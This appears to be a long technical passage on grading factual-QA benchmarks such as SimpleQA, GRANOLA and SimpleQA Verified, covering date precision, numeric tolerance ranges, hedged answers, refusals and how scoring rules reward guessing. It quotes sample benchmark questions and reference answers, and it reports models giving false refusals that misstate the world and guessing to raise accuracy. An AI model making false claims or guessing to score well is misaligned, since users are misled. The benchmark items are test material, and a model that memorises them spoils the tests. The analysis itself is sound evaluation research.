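Under Wei and colleagues' grading prompt, an answer needs to contain only what the question asks for, even when the reference has more information. Their example is a question about which episode of *Grey's Anatomy* showed a couple's legal marriage, with the reference "Season 7, Episode 20: White Wedding". Either the episode number or the title is enough. By the same rule, "1960" is a complete answer to "In what year did the flag gain its 50th star?" even if the reference is "July 4, 1960".

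Another instruction tells the grader not to penalise an answer for leaving out what is clear from the question. So if the question asks for a city and the reference answer is "San Francisco, California", "San Francisco" is enough. If a question asked on which day in July 1960 the new flag became official, "the fourth" would be enough, because the question already gives the month and year.

The prompt has no rule specifically about dates, and a bare "when" leaves the grader without clear guidance. Suppose the reference is "July 4, 1960" and the model answers "1960". All three grades are arguable:

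- **Correct**, if "when" asks for no more than a year. The month and day are then extra information in the reference.
- **Not attempted**, if "when" asks for the full date, as in the literal reading of the grades discussed earlier.
- **Incorrect**, by analogy with one of the prompt's examples. Asked for the names of Obama's children, a model that answers only "Malia." gets this grade.

The analogy is weak because "Malia." falsely implies that Obama has one child, whereas "1960" doesn't imply that the event had no particular day. In another example, a response that names Malia and admits uncertainty about the other daughter counts as not attempted. But a model grader that relies on the examples could still apply the "Malia." example to a date. This is a good reason to keep "when" out of the questions, as Wei and colleagues did, instead of adding more grading rules.

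### When to insist on the full date

If a question asks for the day, month and year, a year alone doesn't answer it. Accepting the year would also make the test much easier. Wallat and colleagues found that a 2023 version of GPT-4 dated 77.0% of events correctly to the year but only 56.3% to the day. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 52.8% and 13.0%. These models are old, but the gap shows how much the required precision can affect a score. Date arithmetic needs the full date too, because a program that adds 90 days to a date can't work out the right month without also working out the day. Bhatia and colleagues instruct their grader to mark partial answers wrong.

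The case for leniency is strongest when the question is worded only with "when". A person who asks when the flag gained its 50th star may well be satisfied with "1960", and nothing in the question indicates that a full date is needed. Differences in granularity accounted for 15.0% of the wrongly rejected answers in Kamalloo and colleagues' study of search questions.

Strict grading can also reward guessing. Ellinger and Groh asked Gemma 4 when the film director David Lean died. It answered April 20, 1991, but the correct date was April 16. In 20 further attempts, its responses consistently agreed on April 1991, so it could state the month reliably. If the full date earns a point and any other answer scores zero, "April 1991" earns nothing, while a random day in April has a 1 in 30 chance of earning the point. Under Ellinger and Groh's utility score, the month earns 0.73 and a random day in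 April would average about −0.93. A test with a separate grade for incomplete answers at least distinguishes a model that gives only what it knows from one that makes up the rest.

Existing tests with many "when" questions can compromise by storing a minimum precision with each reference answer. A grader can then reject "the 20th century" where a year is expected, without rejecting a year just because the test-maker copied a full date. For the flag question, the year is a sensible minimum because the law already fixes the month and day.

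## Reference answers with several levels of precision or a numeric range

If a test sets only a minimum precision, every true answer that meets it earns the same credit, so a model gains nothing by giving the full date when "1960" is enough. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) proposed GRANOLA, short for "granularity of labels", which stores several correct answers to each question, from fine to coarse, and gives more credit for matching a finer one. For numerical answers, some test-makers now store a range of acceptable values with each reference.

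### Two scores for each answer

In December 2023, Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT when the economist Mark Bils was born. Its answers included March 22, May 19 and August 15, all in 1958. They give the correct date as December 1, 1958, so all three full dates were wrong, but "1958" would have been right.

A GRANOLA reference is a list of levels. Level 1 holds the most precise answers and the last level holds the least precise. The grader finds the finest level *i* that the model's answer matches and computes two scores:

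accuracy = 1 if the answer matches any level, and 0 otherwise

informativeness = exp(−λ(*i* − 1)), or 0 if the answer matches no level

The evaluator chooses λ, which sets how quickly the credit falls from one level to the next. The last column of the table uses λ = 0.5 as an example.

| Answer | Level | Accuracy | Informativeness | With λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "December 1, 1958" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
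| "December 1958" | 2 | 1 | exp(−λ) | 0.61 |
| "1958" | 3 | 1 | exp(−2λ) | 0.37 |
| "1957" | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Exact match against the full date alone would give "1958" a zero. GRANOLA counts it as accurate but less informative.

The informativeness score depends on which levels are on the list. If the list went straight from the full date to the year, "1958" would be at level 2 and score 0.61 instead of 0.37, though it would tell the user just as much. Answers at the same level can also differ greatly in how informative they are. "Essex" as Fiona Lewis's birthplace and "an economist" as the identity of August von Hayek's child are both at level 2, but the first narrows the answer to one English county, while the second leaves a great many people.

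Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) similarly object in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* that the score compares an answer only with other versions of the same answer. They measure a claim's information by how far it narrows down the possibilities. For example, "born in London" narrows all people down to those born in London. The interval score for dates described earlier works the same way, and it gives a correct year 0.54 regardless of what else is on the list.

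### Building and checking the dataset

To apply the method, Yona and colleagues started from EntityQuestions, an existing dataset that turns facts from Wikidata into questions with templates such as "Where was [X] born?" They added the coarser answers without human labour:

1. They dropped question types whose answers were already coarse, such as which continent a country is in, and kept only questions with a single reference answer.
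2. They looked up Wikidata's short descriptions of the people, places or things named in the question and the answer. In about 30% of cases a name matched several entries, and they took the one with the lowest identification number. For "Berlin", this picks the German capital over towns in Massachusetts and Maryland.
3. They gave the question, answer and descriptions to PaLM 2-L, a Google language model, and asked for a list of increasingly coarse answers. The prompt told it to stop before trivial ones such as "a person".
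4. They used a language model to find descriptions that didn't fit the question, and removed 1,409 questions on this basis. For example, a question about the author of *Enduring Love* had picked up the entry for the 2004 film. They also removed questions with missing or duplicate answers, and deleted any trivial answers that remained.

The resulting dataset, GRANOLA-EQ, has 12,452 questions with an average of 2.9 answers each. The answers for Fiona Lewis's birthplace are "Westcliff-on-Sea", "Essex" and "England".

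Yona and colleagues then checked 124 of the questions by hand and found that all 358 answers were factually correct. In 6% of the sample, an answer was trivial, such as "a music label" for a question about which music label represents a singer. In 9%, the answers were in the wrong order, such as "a public university" before the more specific "a public university in Utah". Ordering mistakes don't affect accuracy, but they distort informativeness.

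The procedure doesn't require a level to mean the same thing in every list. In *Granuscore*, Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) put all the dataset's lists on a common scale from 1 (finest) to 4 (coarsest). "England" appeared 487 times, and its level varied around an average of 3.25, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The researchers trained a program on these lists to estimate how precise any word or phrase is. It put two answers to the same question in the right order of precision 89% of the time. Such a program could compare the precision of answers that nobody has listed in advance, but it doesn't measure whether they are true.

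### Merging several answers into one

A grader that accepts coarse answers makes little difference if the model rarely gives any. Yona and colleagues therefore also proposed Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG), a method for producing coarse answers. DRAG samples several answers to a question, then asks a language model for the most specific answer consistent with all of them. The three wrong birth dates for Bils would merge into "1958". "Hamburg", "Hamburg", "Bonn" and "Berlin" merge into "Germany", whereas a majority vote would return "Hamburg". If the answers have nothing meaningful in common, DRAG outputs "IDK" ("I don't know").

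The experiments used two sizes of PaLM 2, a model family from 2023, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. With ordinary decoding, replacing the single reference with the full list raised accuracy by only about 5 points. For the larger model, 49.5% of answers matched the original reference, 5.6% matched only a coarser one and 44.9% matched no reference. About one in nine of the answers marked wrong against the single reference was therefore correct at a coarser level.

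With DRAG, the difference between the two ways of grading was nearly 20 points, because the model gave many more coarse answers while the grader stayed the same. For the smaller model, correct coarse answers rose from 5% to 20%, and wrong answers fell from 50% to between 35% and 37%. Telling the model to answer "IDK" when uncertain reduced errors by about as much, but the model then declined about 20% of the questions, compared with 7% for DRAG.

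A general measure of similarity in meaning could not replace the lists. Yona and colleagues used BLEURT, a trained model that scores how close two texts are in meaning, to compare the larger model's answers with the original references. Answers that matched only a coarser level scored 0.28 on average, only slightly above the 0.26 for wrong answers. Answers that matched the original reference scored 0.83.

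### Why the matching rule would fail on dates

The paper uses birth dates as an example to introduce GRANOLA, but GRANOLA-EQ contains no date questions. Its 16 question types ask who, where or which company, for example who founded something or where someone died. The 5-point and 20-point gains are therefore not evidence about date questions.

The matching rule would also need to change. An answer matches a level if its token F1, the word-overlap score described earlier, exceeds a threshold. In one of Yona and colleagues' published examples, "London" matches "London Borough of Sutton" with an F1 of 0.40, so the threshold must have been lower. The table shows the F1 of five answers against each level of the list for Bils.

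| Answer | Correct? | "December 1, 1958" | "December 1958" | "1958" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "December 1, 1958" | Yes | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| "1958" | Yes | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 |
| "December 5, 1958" | No | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| "March 22, 1958" | No | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| "December 1, 1985" | No | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0 |

With a threshold just below 0.40, all five answers count as accurate. "1958" matches level 1 and gets the same informativeness as the full date, as do the wrong dates "December 5, 1958" and "December 1, 1985". ChatGPT's "March 22, 1958" matches level 2, as if it had given the right month.

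At a threshold of 0.7, "December 5, 1958" still passes because its overlap with "December 1958" is 0.80. It would have failed against the full date alone, so the additional reference causes this false pass. A threshold of 0.9 grades all five correctly but rejects "in December 1958" because of the extra word. A program that compares the year, month and day separately, as described earlier, avoids these errors.

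F1 has the same weakness with place names. "London Borough of Camden" and "London Borough of Sutton" are different boroughs, but they share three of their four words, so their F1 is 0.75.

### Credit for guesses

Yona and colleagues warn that coarse answers are easier to guess. A model asked where a person with a Russian-sounding name was born could answer "Russia" without knowing anything about that person, but would be much less likely to guess the right city. They found that with DRAG and the full lists, PaLM 2-L's accuracy levelled off for people and things with few Wikipedia page views, instead of continuing to fall. They conclude that the model had coarse knowledge of rare subjects, but some of its correct answers may have been guesses from names.

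Ellinger and Groh compared models' answers to GRANOLA-EQ questions with generic answers based only on the type of question, such as "an author" for a question about who wrote a book. They ranked a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. If both answers were correct, the more precise one won. The generic answers won more often than they lost against all four models, both before and after training the models to adjust their precision. This is another reason to set a minimum precision.

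### Later uses of multi-level scoring

In *InFact*, Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025) trained models with rewards based on each answer's level of precision. An answer at level *j* earned 1/√*j*, declining to answer earned 0, and a wrong answer earned −1. The training questions included 1,000 from GRANOLA. For Llama 3.1 8B, the full training procedure raised GRANOLA accuracy from 61.1% to 74.8%. Informativeness also rose, from 53.4 to 64.2 out of 100, so the model didn't gain accuracy simply by giving vaguer answers.

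Ellinger and Groh tested DRAG on dates, which the original paper had not done. They used the four newer models and the biographical dates described earlier, with 20 samples per question. Both accuracy columns count a true but less precise date as correct, and utility is their interval score, which penalises wrong dates.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, DRAG | Utility, ordinary | Utility, DRAG |
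|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 13.8% | 9.4% | −0.74 | −0.36 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38.4% | 23.3% | −0.24 | −0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.0% | 71.4% | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.0% | 62.9% | −0.03 | 0.20 |

Merging helped the two larger models but lowered the accuracy of the two smaller ones. The smallest model sometimes repeated parts of the prompt instead of combining its answers. Its utility still improved because it gave fewer wrong dates.

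The penalty for a wrong answer can decide which model scores higher. GRANOLA's informativeness score is 0 for both a wrong answer and no answer, so guessing instead of declining can't lower it. Ellinger and Groh scored Qwen3.5-9B before and after training it to give only as much detail as its sampled answers agreed on. On date questions, the original model was slightly ahead when a wrong date scored 0 (0.59 to 0.57), but the trained model led when a wrong date scored −1 (0.38 to 0.20).

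*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler form of partial credit. Its test of 6,000 questions has a fourth grade, "partially correct", for accurate answers at the wrong level of detail. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The reference is "24.8", so the answer "25" is partially correct. The main score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the number of questions. A partially correct answer counts as zero, the same as "I don't know", so a rounded answer avoids a penalty but earns no credit.

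### Agreement to the last significant figure

SimpleQA handles numbers with a general rule in the grading prompt. Wei and colleagues instruct the model grader that a number must be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. If the reference is "120k", then "115k" and "124k" are correct and "113k" is incorrect. ("Around 100k" counts as a hedge, which is a separate matter.)

Under this rule, the tolerance depends on how the source rounded the number. If the reference is "120k", an answer can be off by about 5,000, or 4%. If it is "121k", an answer can be off by only about 500. If it is 8,282, any other whole number fails. The grader also has to decide whether a final zero is significant, and the "120k" example assumes that it is not.

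Another example in the same prompt breaks the rule that a number must match the reference to the last significant figure. For a question about a man's height in metres, the reference is "1.73 m" and the prompt accepts "1.75". The example is meant to show that an answer may leave out the unit, but it could also lead a model grader to accept small numeric differences.

Jackson and colleagues kept both the rule and the height example in their own prompt, and their additions are no more consistent. "100.2 million" is correct when the reference is "100 million", but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the reference is "28", because it has more detail than required. For a software version, "1.5" is incorrect when the reference is "1.5.0", although they describe it as "correct but incomplete", which sounds like their definition of partially correct.

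### A range written into each reference

Haas and colleagues looked for the responses that were hardest for SimpleQA's grader. They had it grade each response ten times with high randomness, then read the ones where its grades disagreed most. Approximate numbers were a recurring cause of disagreement. One question asks how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. The reference answer is 200, and a model had answered three per minute, or 180 per hour.

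For SimpleQA Verified, they removed the rule about significant figures and wrote an acceptable range into each numerical reference that allowed one. The number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019, for example, became "8282 (acceptable range: anything between 8199 and 8365)". The grader no longer has to work out a tolerance, only check whether the number falls inside the range. They sorted the numerical answers into four classes:

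| Class | Typical answers | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No range | Codes, identifiers and errors in the data | 16 | 8% |
| Exact match | Counts up to 50 and inherently exact values | 89 | 44% |
| About ±1% | Measurements and counts from 51 to 10,000 | 84 | 42% |
| About ±5% | Measurements and totals above 10,000 | 12 | 6% |

These changes raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. Unlike token F1, this F-score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Gemini attempted nearly every question, so the rise corresponds to about 20 more answers marked correct. If the table covers the same questions, only 96 of them had a range, and the new ranges changed the verdict on about one in five of those.

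Whether those answers were false failures depends on what the questions asked for. One question was, "What is the exact number of visitors who visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018?" The reference is 2,111,578, with an acceptable range from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157, or 5% either way. The original grader rejected the answer 2,111,532, and the new one accepts it. An error of 46 in two million suggests that the model had learned something close to the real figure, so accepting the answer seems fair in a test of factual memory. But the range also accepts 2.2 million, which is about 88,000 too high and plainly not an exact number. "Two million" fails because it is 6,000 below the range.

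The question and the range therefore imply different levels of precision, just as a date question can ask for a month while its reference answer gives a day. Changing the wording to "About how many people visited…?" would make the question match the range. If the test-maker wants the exact number, the reference has to give that number instead of a range.

Other examples show why a range may need to be set individually. P. N. Bhagwati was Chief Justice of India for 1 year and 161 days, and the range allows one day more or less, which covers the 162 days reached by counting both the first and last day. For the longitude of Lilongwe, 33.7738 degrees, a 1% margin would extend about 36 kilometres in each direction, while the range that Haas and colleagues wrote spans about 5 kilometres from end to end.

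Some ranges are harder to explain. The reference length of a 1989 cycle race in Cape Town is 105 kilometres. A 1% margin would allow answers from roughly 104 to 106, but the stated range is 103 to 107, so a model's answer of 103 is accepted. The allowed error also jumps oddly at the boundaries between classes. The standard margins would allow an error of up to 99 for a reference of 9,900, but up to 505 for a reference of 10,100.

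### Choosing the margin

A percentage margin is unsuitable for years because 5% of 2010 is about 100 years. *ChartQAPro* (2025), a test of questions about charts, allows a 5% error in other numbers but requires years to match exactly. *Evaluating Open-Weight LLMs for Turkish Domain Documents Under Retrieval and Hardware Constraints* (2026) also requires whole-number counts to match exactly, but allows a small margin for ratios, percentages and rounded decimals. Its rule for counts is stricter than the rule for Edinburgh Castle, but a model given the document can read off the exact count, while a model answering from memory may know only the approximate size.

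How strict the scoring should be also depends on the intended use. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a Databricks test based on almost a century of US Treasury bulletins, aims for strict correctness because financial work requires it. *WirelessBench* (2026), which tests calculations for wireless networks, argues for some tolerance because exact scoring treats small rounding differences the same as dangerous errors of unit or magnitude. When the scoring changed from a tolerant rule to a maximum error of 0.1%, GPT-4o's score dropped from 68.0% to 51.8%. The score of a system that used tools to check its calculations dropped only from 84.6% to 79.1%.

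Most of these margins are round numbers that someone judged reasonable. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics calculations, derives them from the questions instead. Its developers randomly changed the decimal inputs to each problem by up to 0.05% and measured how much the answer changed. For each type of problem, they took a value that covered the change in 99% of the problems and added the effect of rounding the final answer. They then chose the smallest margin from a short list that was at least as large as the total. This gave a margin of 1% for most types of problem.

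To measure which mistakes the margins would let through, they also calculated the wrong answers that each of 97 known kinds of error would produce and counted how many the grader rejected. Small errors often passed, including some that violate the official protocol. In the hardest problems on calibrating a radiation beam, a model could leave out either of two required correction factors and still be marked correct every time, even with a margin of 0.5%.

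## Grading hedged answers and refusals

Graders need separate rules for responses that give the right date with a warning that it may be wrong, name two dates, or decline to answer, because an accepted range only sets how far off a number may be. These rules also determine whether a model scores better by guessing or by declining to answer.

### Nine responses under three sets of rules

Suppose the question is "On what date did the US flag gain its 50th star?" and the reference answer is "July 4, 1960". The table compares grades under exact match, the SimpleQA grading prompt by Wei and colleagues, and the SimpleQA Verified prompt by Haas and colleagues.

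| Kind of response | Example | Exact match | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer with a caveat | "I think July 4, 1960, but I'd have to check" | Incorrect | Correct | Correct |
| Wrong answer with a caveat | "Possibly August 21, 1959" | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Approximation | "Around 1960" | Incorrect | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| Several candidates, right final choice | "July 4, 1959 or July 4, 1960, but more likely 1960" | Incorrect | Incorrect | Correct |
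| Several candidates, no choice | "July 4, 1959 or July 4, 1960" | Incorrect | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| Partial answer | "July 1960, but I don't know the day" | Incorrect | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| Request to clarify the question | "Do you mean the new flag or Hawaii's statehood?" | Incorrect | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| Denial of the question's premise | "The flag never gained a 50th star" | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
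| Refusal | "I don't know" | Incorrect | Not attempted | Not attempted |

Exact match fails all nine, so a correct answer with a caveat scores zero, the same as a wrong date. Both SimpleQA prompts ignore the caveat. One of their examples of a correct response names Barack Obama's daughters and adds that the model "would have to double check". A wrong answer with a caveat is still graded incorrect.

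Wei and colleagues grade some approximate answers more leniently than exact ones. When the reference is "120k", they mark "100k" incorrect but "around 100k" and "more than 50k" not attempted, because they say these neither confirm nor contradict the reference. That makes sense for "more than 50k", which is true, but is harder to justify for "around 100k", which only adds "around" to the same wrong number.

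The grade of a refusal can depend on what else the response contains. For example, a refusal to name Obama's children is graded "not attempted" if it gives the number of children as two, but "incorrect" if it gives the number as three.

A model can also correct the question and then answer it. Haas and colleagues found that SimpleQA's grader often gave inconsistent grades to correct answers that added information or corrected an assumption, which is one reason they instruct the grader to ignore extra information. They also added an example of an answer that counts as correct, in which the model first objects to how the question refers to Obama and then names both daughters.

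### Settling on one candidate

In the table, the two SimpleQA prompts differ only in how they grade responses with several candidate answers. Under the original prompt, a response may hedge or guess only if it includes the reference answer and nothing incorrect. Since each question has a single answer, any second candidate is wrong, and naming it makes the response incorrect. Wei and colleagues give the example of a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst, so a response that names him but adds, with some doubt, that van Dijk also scored is graded incorrect.

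The prompt by Haas and colleagues lets a response name several candidates if it "eventually commits to a single candidate answer", and the grader then judges only that candidate. If the response never settles on one, the grader marks it "not attempted". These rules are closer to how a person would understand "1959 or 1960, but more likely 1960".

The new rule is meant to stop models from gaining credit by listing guesses, which works when a grader only checks whether the reference answer appears in the response. A model that lists three equally likely dates now scores no higher than one that answers "I don't know". If it lists the dates and then chooses one, it scores no higher than if it had given only that date.

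Applied literally, the original prompt made lists incorrect. The new rule seems oddly lenient when every date in a list is wrong. "August 21, 1959" is incorrect, but "August 21 or August 22, 1959" is presumably "not attempted" because it doesn't settle on a date. The model scores no better than if it had refused, but the score no longer shows that a user would have received two false dates. The rule also gives no credit for narrowing the answer to two dates, which would help someone who can check both.

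### Whether model graders mark down doubt

A rule that caveats don't count against an answer works only if the grader follows it. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a test of how phrases that express certainty or doubt affect model graders' judgments. All the graders it tested, including GPT-4o, were biased against answers with such phrases, and the bias was stronger for expressions of doubt. A grader with this bias would reject some correct answers because of their caveats.

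These graders date from 2024, and the result may not carry over to SimpleQA's grader, whose prompt permits caveats and includes an example. Graders can also be inconsistent about what counts as a hedge. *Jagged Judges* (2026) found that when someone challenged nine newer models' verdicts on whether political answers hedged or refused, the models often changed those verdicts.

A direct test would give the grader the same correct answer with increasing amounts of doubt and count how often it passes. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) created suitable material for another purpose in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* They took 200 SimpleQA questions with their reference answers and had four models write sentences at five levels of confidence. One question asks how old Ken Noda was when the Reagans invited him to perform at the White House. The sentences range from a plain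 statement that he was 20 to "Perhaps Ken Noda was 20, but I can't say for sure", and the fifth level consists of refusals. Under SimpleQA's rules, the plain statement and the "perhaps" sentence should both pass.

To measure how much confidence a phrase conveys, Tao and colleagues paid people to rate sentences from 0 to 100 and, after strict filtering, kept 1,622 of the sentences as a test set. A small model trained on other human ratings predicted the ratings in this set with a typical error of about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5.

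With such a tool, an evaluator can grade the caveat as well as the answer. When a model's wording conveys 80% confidence, its answers should be right about 80% of the time. For GPT-5 mini on SimpleQA, the average gap between the confidence its wording conveyed and its accuracy was 48 percentage points. The gap fell to 34 points when the prompt included an instruction to hedge if uncertain. SimpleQA's three grades don't reflect this improvement, because a caveat doesn't change an answer's grade.

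### Refusals that contain false claims

A response can look like a refusal and still mislead the user. Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *KoSimpleQA*, wrote 938 short questions about Korean culture and found that the existing grading prompt used "not attempted" too freely. They changed the prompt so that three kinds of response count as incorrect:

- **False refusals.** Asked who was the first non-Italian to receive the International Puccini Award, a model replied that the name was hard to give because there were no clear records. The answer is the soprano Sumi Jo, and records do exist.
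- **Irrelevant answers.** Asked for a painter's courtesy name, a model named the wrong painter and gave no courtesy name at all.
- **Broken text.** One response about a piano competition turned into gibberish in several languages.

They then compared the grader with human experts on whether to grade a response as incorrect or not attempted. Agreement rose from 75.27% with the initial prompt to 97.58% with the new one. The comparison covers responses from only one model, HCX SEED 14B Think. The gain would probably be smaller for a model that simply answers "I don't know" when it declines, since the initial prompt already handled that response.

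The change moves responses from "not attempted" to "incorrect", so it doesn't affect the share of correct answers but lowers any score that penalises wrong ones. Haas and colleagues instead added examples to make their grader treat more kinds of evasion as "not attempted". In one response that had confused their grader, the model claimed that the television series *Severance* doesn't give the exact number of years a character worked in his department, although the reference answer is 7. That response would presumably be graded "incorrect" under the Korean test's rule.

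There is a good case for the stricter rule. Unlike "I don't know", which truthfully describes the model, "there are no clear records" is a false claim about the world, and a user who believes it may stop looking.

However, the new prompt is not fully consistent. It reserves "not attempted" for responses that admit ignorance and offer no alternative answer, explanation or guess. But it keeps an older example in which the model names three possible pairs of daughters without choosing, and labels that response "not attempted", which the new rule does not allow. The high agreement suggests that this conflict seldom mattered for the one model tested, but it could matter more for a model that often lists candidates.

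### Whether failing a refusal is a false failure

"I don't know" isn't a correct answer to the flag question, so marking it wrong is not a false failure if the test measures how many correct answers a model gives.

Questions that are unanswerable, ill-posed or missing necessary details are an exception, because declining is the right response and a grader should mark it correct. *AbstentionBench* tests models on such questions, and its results show that training models to reason often makes them worse at declining.

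On ordinary questions, scoring refusals as zero misleads anyone who reads the score as a measure of knowledge. Ko and colleagues tested HCX SEED-14B on their questions in Korean and in English translation. The model answered 31.6% correctly and declined 6.1% in Korean, but answered 8.5% correctly and declined 44.9% in English. With its reasoning mode on, it declined 0.6% of the English questions and answered 15.3% correctly.

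They interpret this gain as reasoning bringing out knowledge the model had failed to express. But with or without reasoning, the model was right on 15.4% of the questions it attempted, so the gain could come entirely from attempting more questions.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to reliability. Here are four results on SimpleQA Verified from Haas and colleagues, in percent. The column for incorrect answers is calculated from the others, and the F-score combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on the questions the model attempted.

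| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8 | 69.1 | 3.1 | 28.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 28.3 |
| o4-mini | 23.0 | 73.5 | 3.5 | 23.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.3 | 23.1 | 59.6 | 24.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash has much higher accuracy than Claude Opus 4, but it gives about 69 wrong answers per 100 questions, while Claude gives about 16. Their F-scores are equal, so the F-score doesn't show this difference in wrong answers either.

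Repeating the test won't average out these differences, because a model's refusal rate seems to be stable. In a rerun for Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, GPT-5 nano attempted 42.2% of the questions, the same percentage as in the original results.

### When guessing raises the score

A scoring rule can reward refusing over answering wrongly. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *p* points. If a model has a probability *q* of being right, its expected score from answering is

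*q* − *p*(1 − *q*)

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a refusal scores 0 and a wrong answer loses *p* points. If a model has probability *q* of being right, its expected score for answering is *q* − *p*(1 − *q*), which is above zero when *q* > *p* / (1 + *p*). With no penalty, answering is worthwhile if the model has any chance of being right. With *p* = 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% confident. The threshold is 75% for *p* = 3 and 90% for *p* = 9.

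SimpleQA's F-score has no explicit penalty, but it also sets a threshold. Let *N* be the number of questions, *A* the number attempted and *C* the number answered correctly. The F-score is the harmonic mean of *C*/*N* and *C*/*A*, which simplifies to

F = 2*C* / (*N* + *A*)

If the model attempts one more question, *A* rises by 1 and *C* rises by *q* on average, so the expected score becomes 2(*C* + *q*) / (*N* + *A* + 1). This is higher than before when

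*q* > *C* / (*N* + *A*) = F/2

Wei and colleagues warn that the F-score rewards guessing when a model is at least 50% sure. The exact threshold is half the model's F-score, which is below 50% unless the score is a perfect 1. For models like those in their 2024 paper, the threshold is below 25%.

"Measuring short-form factuality in large language models" reported that GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, and declined 1.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% incorrectly, and declined 35.0%. The table shows points per 100 questions under four scoring rules.

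| Scoring rule | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (*p* = 0) | 38.2 | 28.9 | 0% |
| F-score | 38.4 | 35.0 | 19.2% for GPT-4o, 17.5% for Claude |
| Penalty of 1 | −22.6 | −7.2 | 50% |
| Penalty of 9 | −509.0 | −296.0 | 90% |

GPT-4o leads Claude on accuracy and, by a smaller margin, on the F-score, but Claude leads when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.38 points. If Claude had guessed on every question it declined, its F-score would have risen if more than 17.5% of those guesses were right, and would have passed GPT-4o's if more than about 27% were.

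Under the F-score, a weak model gains more from guessing than a strong one does. Claude 3 Haiku had an F-score of 8.2 and declined 75.3% of the questions. If it had guessed on all the questions it declined and been right 5% of the time, its score would have risen to 8.9, but it would also have given about 72 more wrong answers for every 100 questions on the test.

An explicit penalty avoids this, but someone has to choose *p*, and Wei and colleagues admit the choice is somewhat arbitrary. A penalty can also rank a useless model above models that are often wrong. With a penalty of 1, a model that refused every question would score 0 and beat both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

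### The argument that grading encourages false answers

A model taking SimpleQA usually isn't told the formula, so these incentives act mainly on developers, who use test scores to choose between models and training methods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is why models keep hallucinating, or stating plausible falsehoods. When answers are graded only as right or wrong, a model can gain from guessing but never from expressing uncertainty, so developers who select models for accuracy also select for guessing.

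"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that adding new hallucination tests won't solve the problem as long as the prominent leaderboards reward guessing, and proposes changing how existing tests score answers. The paper uses grading to explain only why hallucinations persist. It gives a separate statistical explanation of why learning from text produces false statements in the first place.

OpenAI adds in *Why language models hallucinate*, its web summary of the paper, that accuracy will never reach 100% because some real questions have no answer. Better models would not remove the incentive to guess on those questions.

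Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They propose "open rubric" tests, which state the scoring rule next to each question. With a penalty of 1, the prompt would state that wrong answers lose a point, so the model should decline if it is less than 50% sure. The rule could instead give credit for declining. A penalty of *p* creates the same incentive as a credit of *p*/(1 + *p*) for declining, so a penalty of 3 is equivalent to 75% credit.

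They tested this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with a simple method for reducing hallucinations. A model answers twice, checks whether its answers agree, and declines if they don't. Each cell in the table gives the average score per question without this check, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.46, 0.55 |
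| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When scoring penalizes wrong answers, the check raises every model's score whether or not the prompt states the scoring rule, so the penalty alone is enough to reverse the incentive in this experiment. Stating the rule also lets the models adjust to it. GPT-5's score without the check rises from 0.05 to 0.18 when the prompt includes the rule.

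Kalai and colleagues also report that the method improves accuracy when the prompt states that wrong answers carry no penalty. But that prompt did not allow the model to decline, so they changed the method to have the model pick the better of its two answers. The improvement therefore shows the value of a second try rather than of declining.

They acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A test that states one measures whether a model can adjust its caution when told to, and may not show how cautious the model is in ordinary use. They also note that a three-grade scale doesn't account for phrases such as "I would guess".

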